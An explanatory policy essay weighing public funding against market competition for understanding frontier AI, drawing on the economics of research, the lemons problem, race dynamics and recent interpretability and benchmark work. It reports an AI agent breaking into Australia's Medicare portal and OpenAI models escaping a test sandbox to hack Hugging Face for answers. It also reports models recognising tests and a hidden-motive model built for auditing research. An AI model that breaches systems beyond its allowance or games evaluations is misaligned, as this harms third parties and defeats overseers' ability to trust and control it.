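# Does national leadership in AI depend on government understanding of frontier systems, or is market competition enough?

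## What the claim says and what counts as leadership

People in American technology policy disagree about how much a government has to know about the most capable AI systems for its country to lead in AI. Some think public money and public institutions must produce part of that knowledge. Others expect the companies that build the systems, and the customers and insurers who bear the risks of using them, to find out enough on their own. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, published by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) on the legal-policy site Lawfare on 13 May 2026, makes the case for public effort. It argues that whichever nation best understands frontier AI will probably be in the best position to deploy it at scale, which means putting it to routine use across firms, public services and armed forces, and that this understanding "will not emerge automatically from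 market competition alone".

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were two examples. Here, understanding such a model means knowing what it can do, where it fails and how dependable it is.

Researchers try to understand frontier systems in two main ways. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give it a hundred faulty programs and count how many it repairs, or try to talk it out of refusing to help with a weapon. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, which consist of vast numbers of arithmetic operations that nobody wrote by hand. Evaluations cover only the situations that testers thought of. The main attraction of interpretability is that knowing why a model behaves as it does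 could help researchers predict what it would do in other situations, but so far they can explain its behaviour only partly.

Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly over repeated tries and under changed conditions. A very capable model can still be unreliable on long jobs. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

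### The setting and the remedies

Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote when the US administration seemed to be changing course. People who wanted frontier models tested before release had long been at odds with people who wanted them built and sold fast, and President Trump had sided with the second group. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) promised to free companies from "bureaucratic red tape". But it also said that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", that this makes them hard to use where lives are at stake, and that the government should invest in research on the problem. So the 2026 change of course had some roots in the deregulatory plan.

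By May 2026 reporters were describing a planned executive order on information-sharing between AI companies and the government's cybersecurity programmes. Frazier and Rozenshtein took this as a sign of interest in "dominating AI by understanding it", but warned that the signals were inconsistent. They were right about the inconsistency. The White House put off a signing ceremony on 21 May for fear of hurting American competitiveness and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump signed the order on 2 June. Developers may now voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. Cameron (2026) described this as a break with the earlier hands-off approach in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s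 stance*. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter called the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). By 29 September, when the White House announced another order and an accord with industry, the vice president was again praising cooperation with the companies over regulation, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

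Frazier and Rozenshtein propose investment in basic research, closer coordination between government and industry, and institutions that can turn technical findings into public trust and practical readiness. Specifically, they want Congress to establish the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in law and fund it better. The NAIRR is a programme that gives researchers computing power, data and models. They also want more AI experts in government and more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026.

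The president could take other measures on his own. He could use section 705 of the Defense Production Act to survey the leading labs every quarter about what their best models can do, including models they use only internally. Section 708 lets him bring companies together to make voluntary agreements for the national defence. Labs could then share methods for reducing cyber and biological risks, and agree on conditions under which none of them would release a model with certain capabilities. Such talks would normally risk antitrust lawsuits, but section 708 gives participants a defence in court, provided the attorney general has found that no less anticompetitive route would reasonably serve the purpose. Frazier and Rozenshtein also propose restaffing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had lost about a third of its workforce.

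This list covers security as much as research, so not all of it is about understanding. A restaffed cybersecurity agency would help hospitals and utilities withstand attacks, and an agreement to hold back a model would slow its deployment, at least for a while. The thesis about deployment supports only part of the list.

### Four links

Frazier and Rozenshtein do not set out their argument step by step, but it needs four steps. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* includes all four, arguing that federal research money leads to understanding, understanding to "justified confidence", confidence to use in high-stakes settings, and that use to American leadership. Each step can fail for different reasons.

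1. **Public investment yields understanding.** This fails if the money only pays for work that companies would have done anyway, or if the problem resists the money. Interpretability may be such a problem. The author of the Federation of American Scientists memo concedes that the field is hard and has attracted sceptics, and cites a company projection of 5 to 10 years before anyone reliably understands the inside of a model. Models turn over far faster than that. A commission behind the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) counted about eighteen new frontier models from the leading labs in its eight months of work.

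2. **Understanding yields justified confidence.** A careful test can show that a system is worse than its buyers thought, and then the justified response is less confidence. The knowledge also has to reach the people who decide. When the White House chose to keep its testing framework secret, Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, objected that outsiders could not judge the criteria, the evaluators or the results. He accepts that the point of an evaluation is to build trust, and argues that a hidden one cannot do so. Knowledge can go astray inside a government too: according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the testing centre had only a peripheral part in the decision to put export controls on two Anthropic models.

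3. **Confidence yields deployment.** The National Security Commission on AI, an official US body, warned in 2021 that if AI systems are unpredictable "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them". Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) contains a commercial version of the warning: companies that rush untrustworthy models to market scare customers away. The link fails if something other than distrust is holding users back. The International Center for Law & Economics blames federal rules that presuppose a human operator, and differing state laws. It also fails, in a different way, if people use what they do not trust. In a Gallup survey that the Atlantic Council cites, more than half of young Americans used AI daily or weekly while their hopefulness about it fell. And a government that takes an interest in models can interrupt their use. Anthropic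 shut down its Claude Fable model for weeks in 2026 because it saw no other way to comply with the new export controls, an episode that Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, treats as licensing in disguise.

4. **Deployment yields national leadership.** Other countries can read published research and test results, and their firms can buy the same models. A rival might also deploy just as widely while knowing less. During 2025 Chinese open models, which anyone may download and run, went from 1.2 to 30 percent of use in data from the OpenRouter platform, by the Atlantic Council's account. A firm that adopts one of them gets the use of a model that its own country may have had no part in building or testing.

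### Who has to understand

"The nation" in the thesis can mean several things. A nation understands frontier AI if the knowledge exists anywhere within it, including inside a company. Frazier and Rozenshtein give the example of researchers at Anthropic who found a way to translate a model's internal numbers into ordinary text. If private labs keep producing work like that, the nation could understand its models well while its officials knew very little.

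A further claim is that the government must pay for research that others carry out, as it does through NAIRR. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to study security problems in AI coding assistants. Findings from such research are useful to any firm whose programmers rely on these tools, whether or not officials read them.

Some go further and say that officials must have the knowledge themselves. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want a government team with the mandate, access and skill to produce "answers the market won't". Their sample questions include how far American labs are ahead of Chinese ones and whether foreign models contain backdoors. They point out that the agency charged with defending American infrastructure still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release, even though the model marked a jump in AI's ability to carry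 out large cyberattacks.

That argument is strong for defence and export controls, but weaker for a bank deciding whether to let a model read loan applications. Showing that government needs expertise does not by itself show that this expertise will speed up the use of AI across the economy. The two questions do overlap, because the government is a very large user of software, and in the armed forces they are nearly the same. "Governmental understanding" covers both what officials know and what public money pays others to find out, and evidence that one is valuable does not show that the other is.

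### Leading in what, and for whom

A country can lead in AI by building the most capable models or by using them most widely and profitably. Frazier and Rozenshtein define dominance as developing and deploying the most capable models faster and on a larger scale than adversaries do, which covers both. In its 2025 plan, the U.S. federal government set separate goals of having the most powerful systems and leading in their use, and it identified slow adoption by large, established organisations as the bottleneck. The Atlantic Council's commissioners considered adoption as important as developing new models.

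The difference between leadership in building AI and leadership in using it matters because the record so far is not the same for both. American labs built the world's leading models while federal officials said that nobody understood those models well, and while federal spending on AI research had levelled off at around $3.3 billion a year, according to the Atlantic Council. Leadership in building has therefore not required deep government understanding so far. It is much less clear whether leadership in use requires it.

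Frazier and Rozenshtein first claim that the nation with the best understanding will *likely* be best placed, but a few lines later they call understanding "a prerequisite for sustained AI leadership", which makes it necessary. The weaker claim is easy to accept because nearly any knowledge helps someone, but it leaves open whether the understanding helps enough to justify its cost. A single country that led in use without the understanding would disprove the stronger claim. The claim most worth testing is probably an intermediate one, that where mistakes do serious harm, as in medicine or military operations, ignorance of how a system fails at some point becomes the main obstacle to using it.

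The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology firms, objects to any talk of a national race. Its researchers say that since the mid-2010s, actors with industry motives have invoked an AI "arms race" between the United States and China to fend off regulation, including a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust bills in 2022. They argue that the same talk has more recently helped the companies win state support and present themselves as too strategically important to fail.

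The objection has some merit. The Atlantic Council's commission included people from Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, and the antitrust defence that Frazier and Rozenshtein recommend would go first to the leading labs. But an argument can be true whoever gains from it, and these two use the race to argue for more scrutiny of the labs. The AI Now Institute's researchers also grant that the race now hurts some firms as well as helping them, since export controls close off a huge market for Nvidia's chips. Their objection is strongest against calling leadership "national", because a country's AI companies can prosper from wide deployment without most of its people being better off, and a ranking of countries would not show the difference.

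### The market-only view

On the market-only view, companies have the strongest reason to find out where a model fails, because they lose customers when it does. Buyers test products before their businesses depend on them. Courts make careless developers pay for harm. Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they fund safety research, write standards and audit the firms they cover. These people see how firms use the systems, and they can adapt faster than a regulator can.

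Trout, Dattani and Kvist make the insurers' part of the case well in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, but they are not neutral. Dattani and Kvist founded a company that develops standards and audits for AI insurance, and Trout consults for it. The usual objection is that part of a discovery's value spills over to people who didn't pay for it. A post from the Institute for Law & AI answers with the example of a fire-resistant house. Its owner has no reason to pay for the protection it gives the houses next door, but an insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood does.

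Much of the writing on this side is about regulation rather than whether government needs to understand frontier systems. Chilson (2025), in testimony to Congress, urged lawmakers to remove old regulatory barriers and resist new ones. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends applying existing law and gathering evidence before imposing mandates that would be hard to undo. Neither argument is a reason to oppose a research grant or a voluntary test, and the advice to wait for better evidence leaves open who should collect it.

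Trout and colleagues write that businesses will not adopt technology they cannot trust. Frazier and Rozenshtein also think this, so proof that trust drives adoption would not settle the dispute. They disagree about who supplies the knowledge, and whether anything important is missed when the government does not pay for it.

Few people hold a purely market-only view. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the market-friendly American Enterprise Institute, lists interpretability among the areas that may need more federal involvement. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, calls for more capacity at the federal testing centre. The common middle position is that markets supply some kinds of knowledge and not others. Researchers at the Institute for Progress would focus government staff on weapons risks,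 foreign models and hidden backdoors, and assign few to measuring general capabilities, because industry "already excels" at that. Writers at the Atlantic Council add interpretability and other research that has no direct commercial payoff and that academics lack the computing power to do. Frazier and Rozenshtein also hold a middle position, since they credit the labs with impressive results and deny only that competition *alone* is enough.

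The middle position leaves a lot of room for disagreement, for example over insurance. Trout and colleagues admit that good risk models for frontier systems are still missing, and expect private firms to build them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers are meanwhile excluding AI from their policies. It proposes a partly public remedy, with government licences for independent verifiers and a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers to absorb.

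## Why competing firms may learn too little about their own systems

The view that competition alone will produce too little understanding of frontier models rests on an argument about scientific research that the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow developed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with roots in the US Air Force. Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959, and Arrow followed with a more formal treatment in 1962.

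Nelson asked why private companies spend less than would be good for society on basic research, which aims to explain something rather than to make a particular product. A firm will pay for research if it expects to earn more than the research costs. Applied research often meets that condition, but the results of basic research are hard to foresee and tend to be useful in fields where the firm does no business. Nelson illustrated this unpredictability with Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera. Pasteur accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain, and they recovered. When he later gave the same birds a fresh culture, they stayed healthy, so he changed course to find out why.

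Nelson expected the firms that pay for basic research to be those with many different products, since they are more likely to find a use for whatever they discover. An AI developer that sells one general-purpose model to hospitals, banks and programmers is rather like such a firm. His argument implies that frontier developers will do more basic research than most companies, though still less than would be worth doing.

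Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information. He pointed out that research is risky and that firms cannot simply insure against failure, because a researcher who gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but only imperfectly.

Firms also struggle to keep the gains from what they learn. Using information tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Arrow imagined someone discovering that a certain metal resists heat. The discoverer might manage to charge people who use the metal for that purpose, but another inventor might use the discovery as a clue to test chemically related metals without paying for it. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they have it, and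 then they no longer need to pay. A developer trying to sell its rivals a list of the ways their models fail would face this problem.

Finally, letting one more person use existing information costs almost nothing, so any price keeps out people who would have benefited. A firm that successfully guards its findings therefore makes its research profitable but wastes part of its value. Arrow concluded that firms would underinvest in research, especially basic research, and that the government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" should pay for some of it. That description could include universities and charities.

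### A study that nobody pays for

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Research findings are never used up, and it is often hard to stop others from using them, so they are often public goods.

Suppose five developers sell similar models, and one of them, A, is considering a study of why such models become unreliable on long tasks. The study costs 100. It would be worth 40 to A and 30 to each of the four rivals, who would read the results or hire people who know them. The total value is 40 + (4 × 30) = 160, which is 60 more than the cost. But A would lose 60 if it paid for the study alone, and any rival that did so would lose 70, so no firm funds it.

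The five could split the cost, as American chip makers did in the Sematech consortium. Each would pay 20 and come out ahead. But a rival that stays out gets its 30 without paying. If one stays out, the other four pay 25 each and still gain a little. If two stay out, the remaining three must pay 33 each, which is more than the 30 the result is worth to two of them, so the deal collapses.

Suppose that A has most of the market, so that the study is worth 120 to A and 10 to each rival. The total is still 160, but A will pay for the study without help because it gains 20. If the government paid instead, it would save A money but produce no additional knowledge. This is called crowding out, where public spending replaces private spending that would have happened anyway.

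Secrecy can also make the study profitable. If A could win customers worth another 70 by keeping the results to itself, it would spend 100 to gain 110. But its rivals' customers would go on using models with the same fault, and each rival might then pay to repeat the study.

Some advocates of federal funding think AI is like the first case. Watney (2023), in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, told Congress that companies naturally spend less time on a general understanding of how models make decisions than on finding commercial applications. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, a 2026 advocacy piece from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the science of making AI dependable a collective good that the market will supply too slowly. It attributes this to competition between developers and the difficulty of the research. The difficulty is a weaker reason than it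 looks, since the research is hard for universities too. It matters mainly because it makes the research riskier, which was part of Arrow's case. Neither source estimates how much a developer could earn from such research, and the example depends on that amount.

### What buyers cannot see

A firm that could learn a lot about its own systems may still have little reason to if buyers can't tell whether it has. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described this kind of problem as a "market for lemons", after the American slang for bad used cars.

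Suppose half the AI systems on sale are dependable and worth 100 to a buyer, and the other half are undependable and worth 40. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average, 70. If a dependable system costs 80 to build, its maker loses money and leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only undependable systems are left, and the price falls to 40. Nobody sells dependable systems any more, even though buyers would pay more than 80 for one if they could identify it.

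In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all held posts at OpenAI at the time, argue that AI has a problem of this kind. Just as airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software, customers will find it difficult to judge the safety of a complex model, so they cannot pay more for a safer one or put pressure on a developer that neglects safety. They could wait to see which systems fail, but by then some of the harm may be irreversible. Developers may not know how safe their systems are either, and a company that is overconfident about its model will spend too little on testing it, even if it is honest with customers.

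Business customers are better placed than people buying used cars because they can try a model on their own work before buying it. Sellers can also offer warranties or pay an outside tester. These measures should work well for common faults, but much less well for rare ones. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. A buyer would need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A large bank could run a trial like that, but a small clinic could not. If somebody published the result of such a trial, every other buyer could use it for free, so the test is a public good.

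### The Medicare portal

The people who need to know about a fault may not be customers. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was working on a task about medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

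Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to describe what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

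The damage seems to have been slight. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said the access had happened during internal training and evaluation.

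This case gives some support to the market-only view, because OpenAI's own search found a breach that Australia's security agencies had missed. But OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the portal's owner. Australians whose government ran the portal couldn't punish the company by switching to another product, because the agent was not a product that anyone had bought. Government tests of models on sale would probably have missed the problem too, since OpenAI held the records of its internal runs. A duty to report such incidents quickly would have helped more in this case than a research grant, provided that someone read the reports.

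### The race between developers

Askell and colleagues also argue that competition can make developers less careful than they would like to be. Testing takes time and money that a company could spend on releasing its system sooner. If being first is valuable, a company that cuts its testing improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut their testing too.

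A made-up example shows when this happens. Two equally matched labs are about to release similar models. Releasing first is worth 100 and releasing second is worth 40. If both test thoroughly, or neither does, each has an even chance of releasing first, which is worth 70 on average. A lab that tests thoroughly also avoids 10 in later repairs and lost customers, but if its rival doesn't test, it will certainly release second. The table gives one lab's expected gain.

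| | The rival tests | The rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab tests** | 80 | 50 |
| **This lab skips testing** | 100 | 70 |

If the rival tests, a lab gets 100 by skipping testing and 80 by testing. If the rival skips, it gets 70 by skipping and 50 by testing. Both labs therefore skip and get 70 each, although each would get 80 if both tested. If coming first were worth 75 and coming second 65, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. In this simple model, labs skip testing whenever half the gap between the two prizes is larger than the benefit of testing.

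The model of Askell and colleagues depends on similar conditions. Being first must bring at least a moderate advantage, several companies must be competing closely, and no leader can be entrenched. Money spent on responsible development must also do less for speed than the same money spent elsewhere. They admit that the advantage of being first may be small. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. They intend the paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

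This argument applies only to some kinds of competition. A price war has the same structure as the race between AI companies, since every seller would be better off if all of them kept prices up, but the public benefits when they fail to. The race does harm when people outside the companies bear some of the consequences of carelessness. According to Askell and colleagues, regulation, liability and market pressure are the main reason drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety, because they make the companies bear more of those consequences.

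The paper lists five things that make cooperation easier, four of which correspond to numbers in the table. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain a lot when everyone does (a higher 80), lose little by being the only careful one (a higher 50), gain little from being the only careless one (a lower 100), and suffer badly if everyone is careless (a lower 70). The fifth is trust, which would not change the outcome for the labs in the table, because a lab does better by skipping tests even when it is certain its rival will test. Trust starts to matter when the 100 drops below 80.

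Public research would help with the race only indirectly, by producing better and faster testing methods that shorten delays. It would not reduce the reward for coming first. An agreement between developers, like those that Frazier and Rozenshtein want the president to arrange under the Defense Production Act, would address the race more directly. The race discourages testing only when testing slows a developer down without making its product much more attractive. If customers want a model that can finish long jobs without errors, a developer wins the race partly by finding out why its model makes mistakes.

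### The case against public science

The best-known critic of public research funding is Terence Kealey, a biochemist. Nelson reviewed his book *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) a year after it came out, in "A Science Funding Contrarian" (*Issues in Science and Technology*). Kealey's "laws" are that countries spend a larger share of their income on research as they grow richer, and that public money for civilian research displaces an even larger amount of private money, so total spending falls. He compared Japan, where the state paid for little civilian research, with Britain, where it paid for a lot. Japan spent more on civilian research in total, relative to the size of its economy, and its high-tech industry was more competitive.

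More recently, *Innovative Economic Growth* (Kealey and Ricketts 2020), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that research is a "contribution good" rather than a public good. It says that much scientific knowledge is tacit, so people acquire it by doing research and talking to other researchers rather than by reading. A firm therefore can't free-ride on its rivals' discoveries, because it has to do research itself to understand and use them. On this view, firms welcome newcomers to their field because they can learn from each new contributor.

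Kealey and Ricketts cite evidence that firms share knowledge with their rivals. In one survey, ten of eleven American steel companies regularly exchanged proprietary information. In an international survey of 102 firms, 23% of the important innovations came from swapping information with rivals. Kealey and Ricketts also point out that Britain and then the United States became the world's leading economies while their governments left civilian research to the market, and that France and the German states funded research systematically and failed to catch up. The surveys are more persuasive than the history, because countries that differ in research policy also differ in many other ways.

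The idea of a contribution good changes the worked example. Suppose each rival has to spend 15 on its own research before it can use firm A's study. Every firm now has a reason to keep some researchers, which is probably part of why AI companies do. But the study still costs 100 and is worth only 40 to A. The need to keep up with others explains why firms do some research, and even why they share it, but it doesn't mean they will pay for the expensive projects that would help everybody.

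Kealey and Ricketts accept that governments may need to fund research where the market fails people, as with rare diseases. They make the same exception where somebody needs to confront companies, as with tobacco and nutrition, and this exception matters a good deal for AI.

In his review, Nelson agreed with Kealey that most government attempts to develop particular technologies for civilian markets had been expensive failures. But he noted that publicly funded research had greatly benefited American agriculture and that drug companies relied on it heavily. He also observed that large electronics firms had cut back their basic research as global competition grew, because more rivals could use the results. If AI developers respond the same way, fiercer competition will give them less reason to do basic research, the opposite of what advocates of relying on the market alone would expect.

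In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), Nelson still agreed with most of his 1959 paper, but he now thought it misleading to treat universities and public laboratories merely as repairs for a failing market. He had also wrongly assumed that nobody could patent basic scientific findings. Patents let firms keep more of the value of such work, but he thought them bad for progress, because rapid progress needs many people trying different ideas. He also no longer believed that science usually comes before technology. The transistor's inventors at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted, and the attempt to explain it led to new physics. In frontier AI, too, working systems have largely come before explanations of how they work.

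### What the measurements show

Economists can test Kealey's claim about displacement. He has drawn support from a 2003 OECD study, *The Sources of Economic Growth in OECD Countries*, which found that faster growth in rich countries was associated with research done by businesses but not with research done by public institutions. The OECD's economists suggested that public research might have drawn resources away from private firms, but they warned that such comparisons could miss slower and less direct effects. The study covered few countries and sorted research by who carried it out rather than who paid for it, so research that a company did with a government grant would count as business research.

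Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested more directly whether public research spending displaces private spending, using data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French firms. Governments don't hand out research money at random, and if officials favour industries that are already growing, public and private spending will rise together even when neither causes the other. Moretti and colleagues therefore used predicted changes in defence research spending, reasoning that military budgets depend more on wars and threats than on an industry's commercial prospects.

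In a 2019 working paper, Moretti and colleagues found that government-financed research and development (R&D) increased private R&D rather than displacing it. They estimated that 10% more government-financed R&D in an industry or firm led to 5% to 6% more privately funded R&D there. The extra private research also raised productivity. The effect in dollars depends on how much the government and private firms already spend. If each spends $100 in an industry, another $10 of public money brings in $5 or $6 of private money.

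The estimate gives an absurd answer when applied to AI as a whole. Watney put private spending on AI worldwide at hundreds of billions of dollars as early as 2023. By the estimate, a 10% increase in the federal government's $3.3 billion for AI research, or $330 million, would raise private spending by 5%, which is $10 billion even if the total is only $200 billion. The study is good evidence that public funding does not always displace private research, but it does not show how much private AI research a public dollar would bring in.

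*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) uses the historical record to classify all significant changes since the Second World War in the research budgets of five major US federal agencies, in order to separate the effect of the funding from other influences on the economy. It finds that more money for non-defence research led to more innovation and eventually to higher business productivity. The December 2025 version implies a return of 140 to 210 percent. An earlier version gave 150 to 300 percent, so the estimate is sensitive to method, but even the lower end is very high.

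This average is stronger evidence than the success of any one programme. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that careful studies of particular programmes may not represent public research in general. But the average covers seven decades of work on health, space, energy and much else, so it is only a loose guide to what a grant for AI interpretability would achieve.

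In the 2023 version of their paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens found no significant effect of defence research on productivity. ITIF (2024), a technology-policy think tank, reports their explanation that innovations from defence research often take a long time to reach the public. By contrast, Moretti and colleagues found productivity gains, although the two studies measured different things in different countries. If Fieldhouse and Mertens's explanation is right, AI research that stays inside security agencies may help those agencies while doing little for the rest of the economy.

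Public AI research could still displace private research by drawing away researchers rather than money. Few researchers know how to analyze the inner workings of a frontier model, and a public laboratory that hires ten of them may be taking them from companies. The country then gains only if they learn something that they would not have learned or published in their old jobs.

### Which knowledge pays

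How far this applies to AI depends on what a developer would learn. A developer can profit from learning why its coding assistant fails on long jobs, because customers notice the improvement and pay for it. This is the case in which firm A gets 120 from a study that costs 100, and public money spent on such studies is most likely to be wasted. Developers have less reason to study faults that are too rare for customers to notice or that harm people other than their customers.

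A general theory of why models trained in a certain way behave unpredictably would be useful to every developer that trains them that way. The largest labs would benefit enough to pay for some of the research, but probably for less than its total benefit would justify. However, other countries can also use a published theory, which weakens the case for national advantage. Moretti and colleagues found that government-funded research in one country increased private research in the same industry abroad.

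A single developer also has little reason to build a common test for frontier models on which its own might do badly, even though every buyer would benefit from one. Watney told Congress that AI labs tend to publicise the benchmarks that make their models look good, or to invent new ones, which leaves buyers without a fair comparison. He pointed to the face recognition tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where a public ranking gives companies a reason to do better on a test they have all accepted.

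Knowledge about a hazard is valuable mostly to its potential victims. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two models, during a test of their hacking ability, had escaped from their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face and its users needed that information at least as much as OpenAI's customers did. Liability gives a developer some reason to look for such dangers, but Askell and colleagues note that a company may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than it could pay. Publishing what it finds can also help attackers. With findings like these, a government may help more by receiving them in confidence and warning the right people than by paying for more research.

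Companies would also rather not learn some things about their own systems. A developer that discovers its best-selling model is less dependable than customers think has good reason to fix the fault, but less reason to disclose it if it can't. If knowing about a fault makes the company easier to sue, it may prefer not to look. Competitors would gladly expose the fault, which is a real strength of markets, although buyers may not believe a rival. But if every frontier model has the same fault, no developer gains by announcing it. Even Kealey and Ricketts, with tobacco in mind, would let the government pay for research in that situation.

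## What companies, private evaluators and insurers find out without public money

Even people who want markets to govern AI rarely think markets are enough on their own. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors can push developers to take care, but they "do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect societal interests". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry. By 2024 he was calling for a regulatory market in AI testing companies, as Hadfield and Clark (2026) point out in *Regulatory Markets*. Kealey and Ricketts come closest to a market-only view, but they wrote about science in general and made exceptions.

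The best argument that market competition is enough is how much companies and private evaluators found out about frontier models in 2026 without public money. They also published some findings that were awkward for the companies concerned.

### What developers learned about their own models

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method that Frazier and Rozenshtein praised. It turns a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model produces while processing words, into text. Anthropic's researchers made three copies of a model, froze the first and collected activations from it. The second copy describes an activation in words, and the third rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The researchers trained these two copies to make the rebuilt activation match the original more closely, because a close match suggests that the description kept most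 of the information.

They then tested the method in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to have a hidden motive, which led to dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data, and succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool, compared with less than 3% without it. The tool's descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and producing them takes too much computation to cover every word of a long transcript.

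Some of the results were useful to the business. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in other languages, and the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. Customers notice that kind of fault, so Anthropic would have had good reason to look for it anyway.

The descriptions contained signs that Claude had recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, compared with under 1% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its scores will be a poor guide to how it behaves in real use. OpenAI had already lost confidence in the benchmark by February 2026, when it said that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the automatic checks it audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

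Anthropic released the code for its method, along with trained versions for several open models, so rivals and universities can use research that Anthropic paid for. They cannot use the method on Claude unless Anthropic gives them access to Claude's activations. Frazier and Rozenshtein object that the labs' research agendas are disjointed. They also suspect companies devote little of their computing power to such work, though they admit they do not know how much.

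### A common test from a competitor

Google's researchers built a common test on which the company's own models might do badly, although the economic argument suggests that a developer has little reason to do so. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how often the best models fail at things that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

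The researchers wrote short questions, kept those that at least one model on a panel from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got wrong at least once in four tries, and then wrote close variants of each. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and the researchers kept the questions that at least three of them solved. After further checks, they had 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

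From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would be right on a single try. They also estimated how often it would give sixteen correct answers in a row when asked each of a family's four questions four times.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
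| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. Their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. If the mistakes had been scattered at random, the average would have been about 60%. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, a weakness that a buyer has a good chance of spotting by trying out the model. The other half came from questions that the model sometimes got right, which a short trial can easily miss.

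The 86% does not estimate how dependable these models are in an office, because the researchers chose questions that models had gotten wrong. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The people who took the test were right 91% of the time on the original questions that passed the checks. The models also worked without tools and answered in a single turn, so the test provides little evidence about agents that work for hours.

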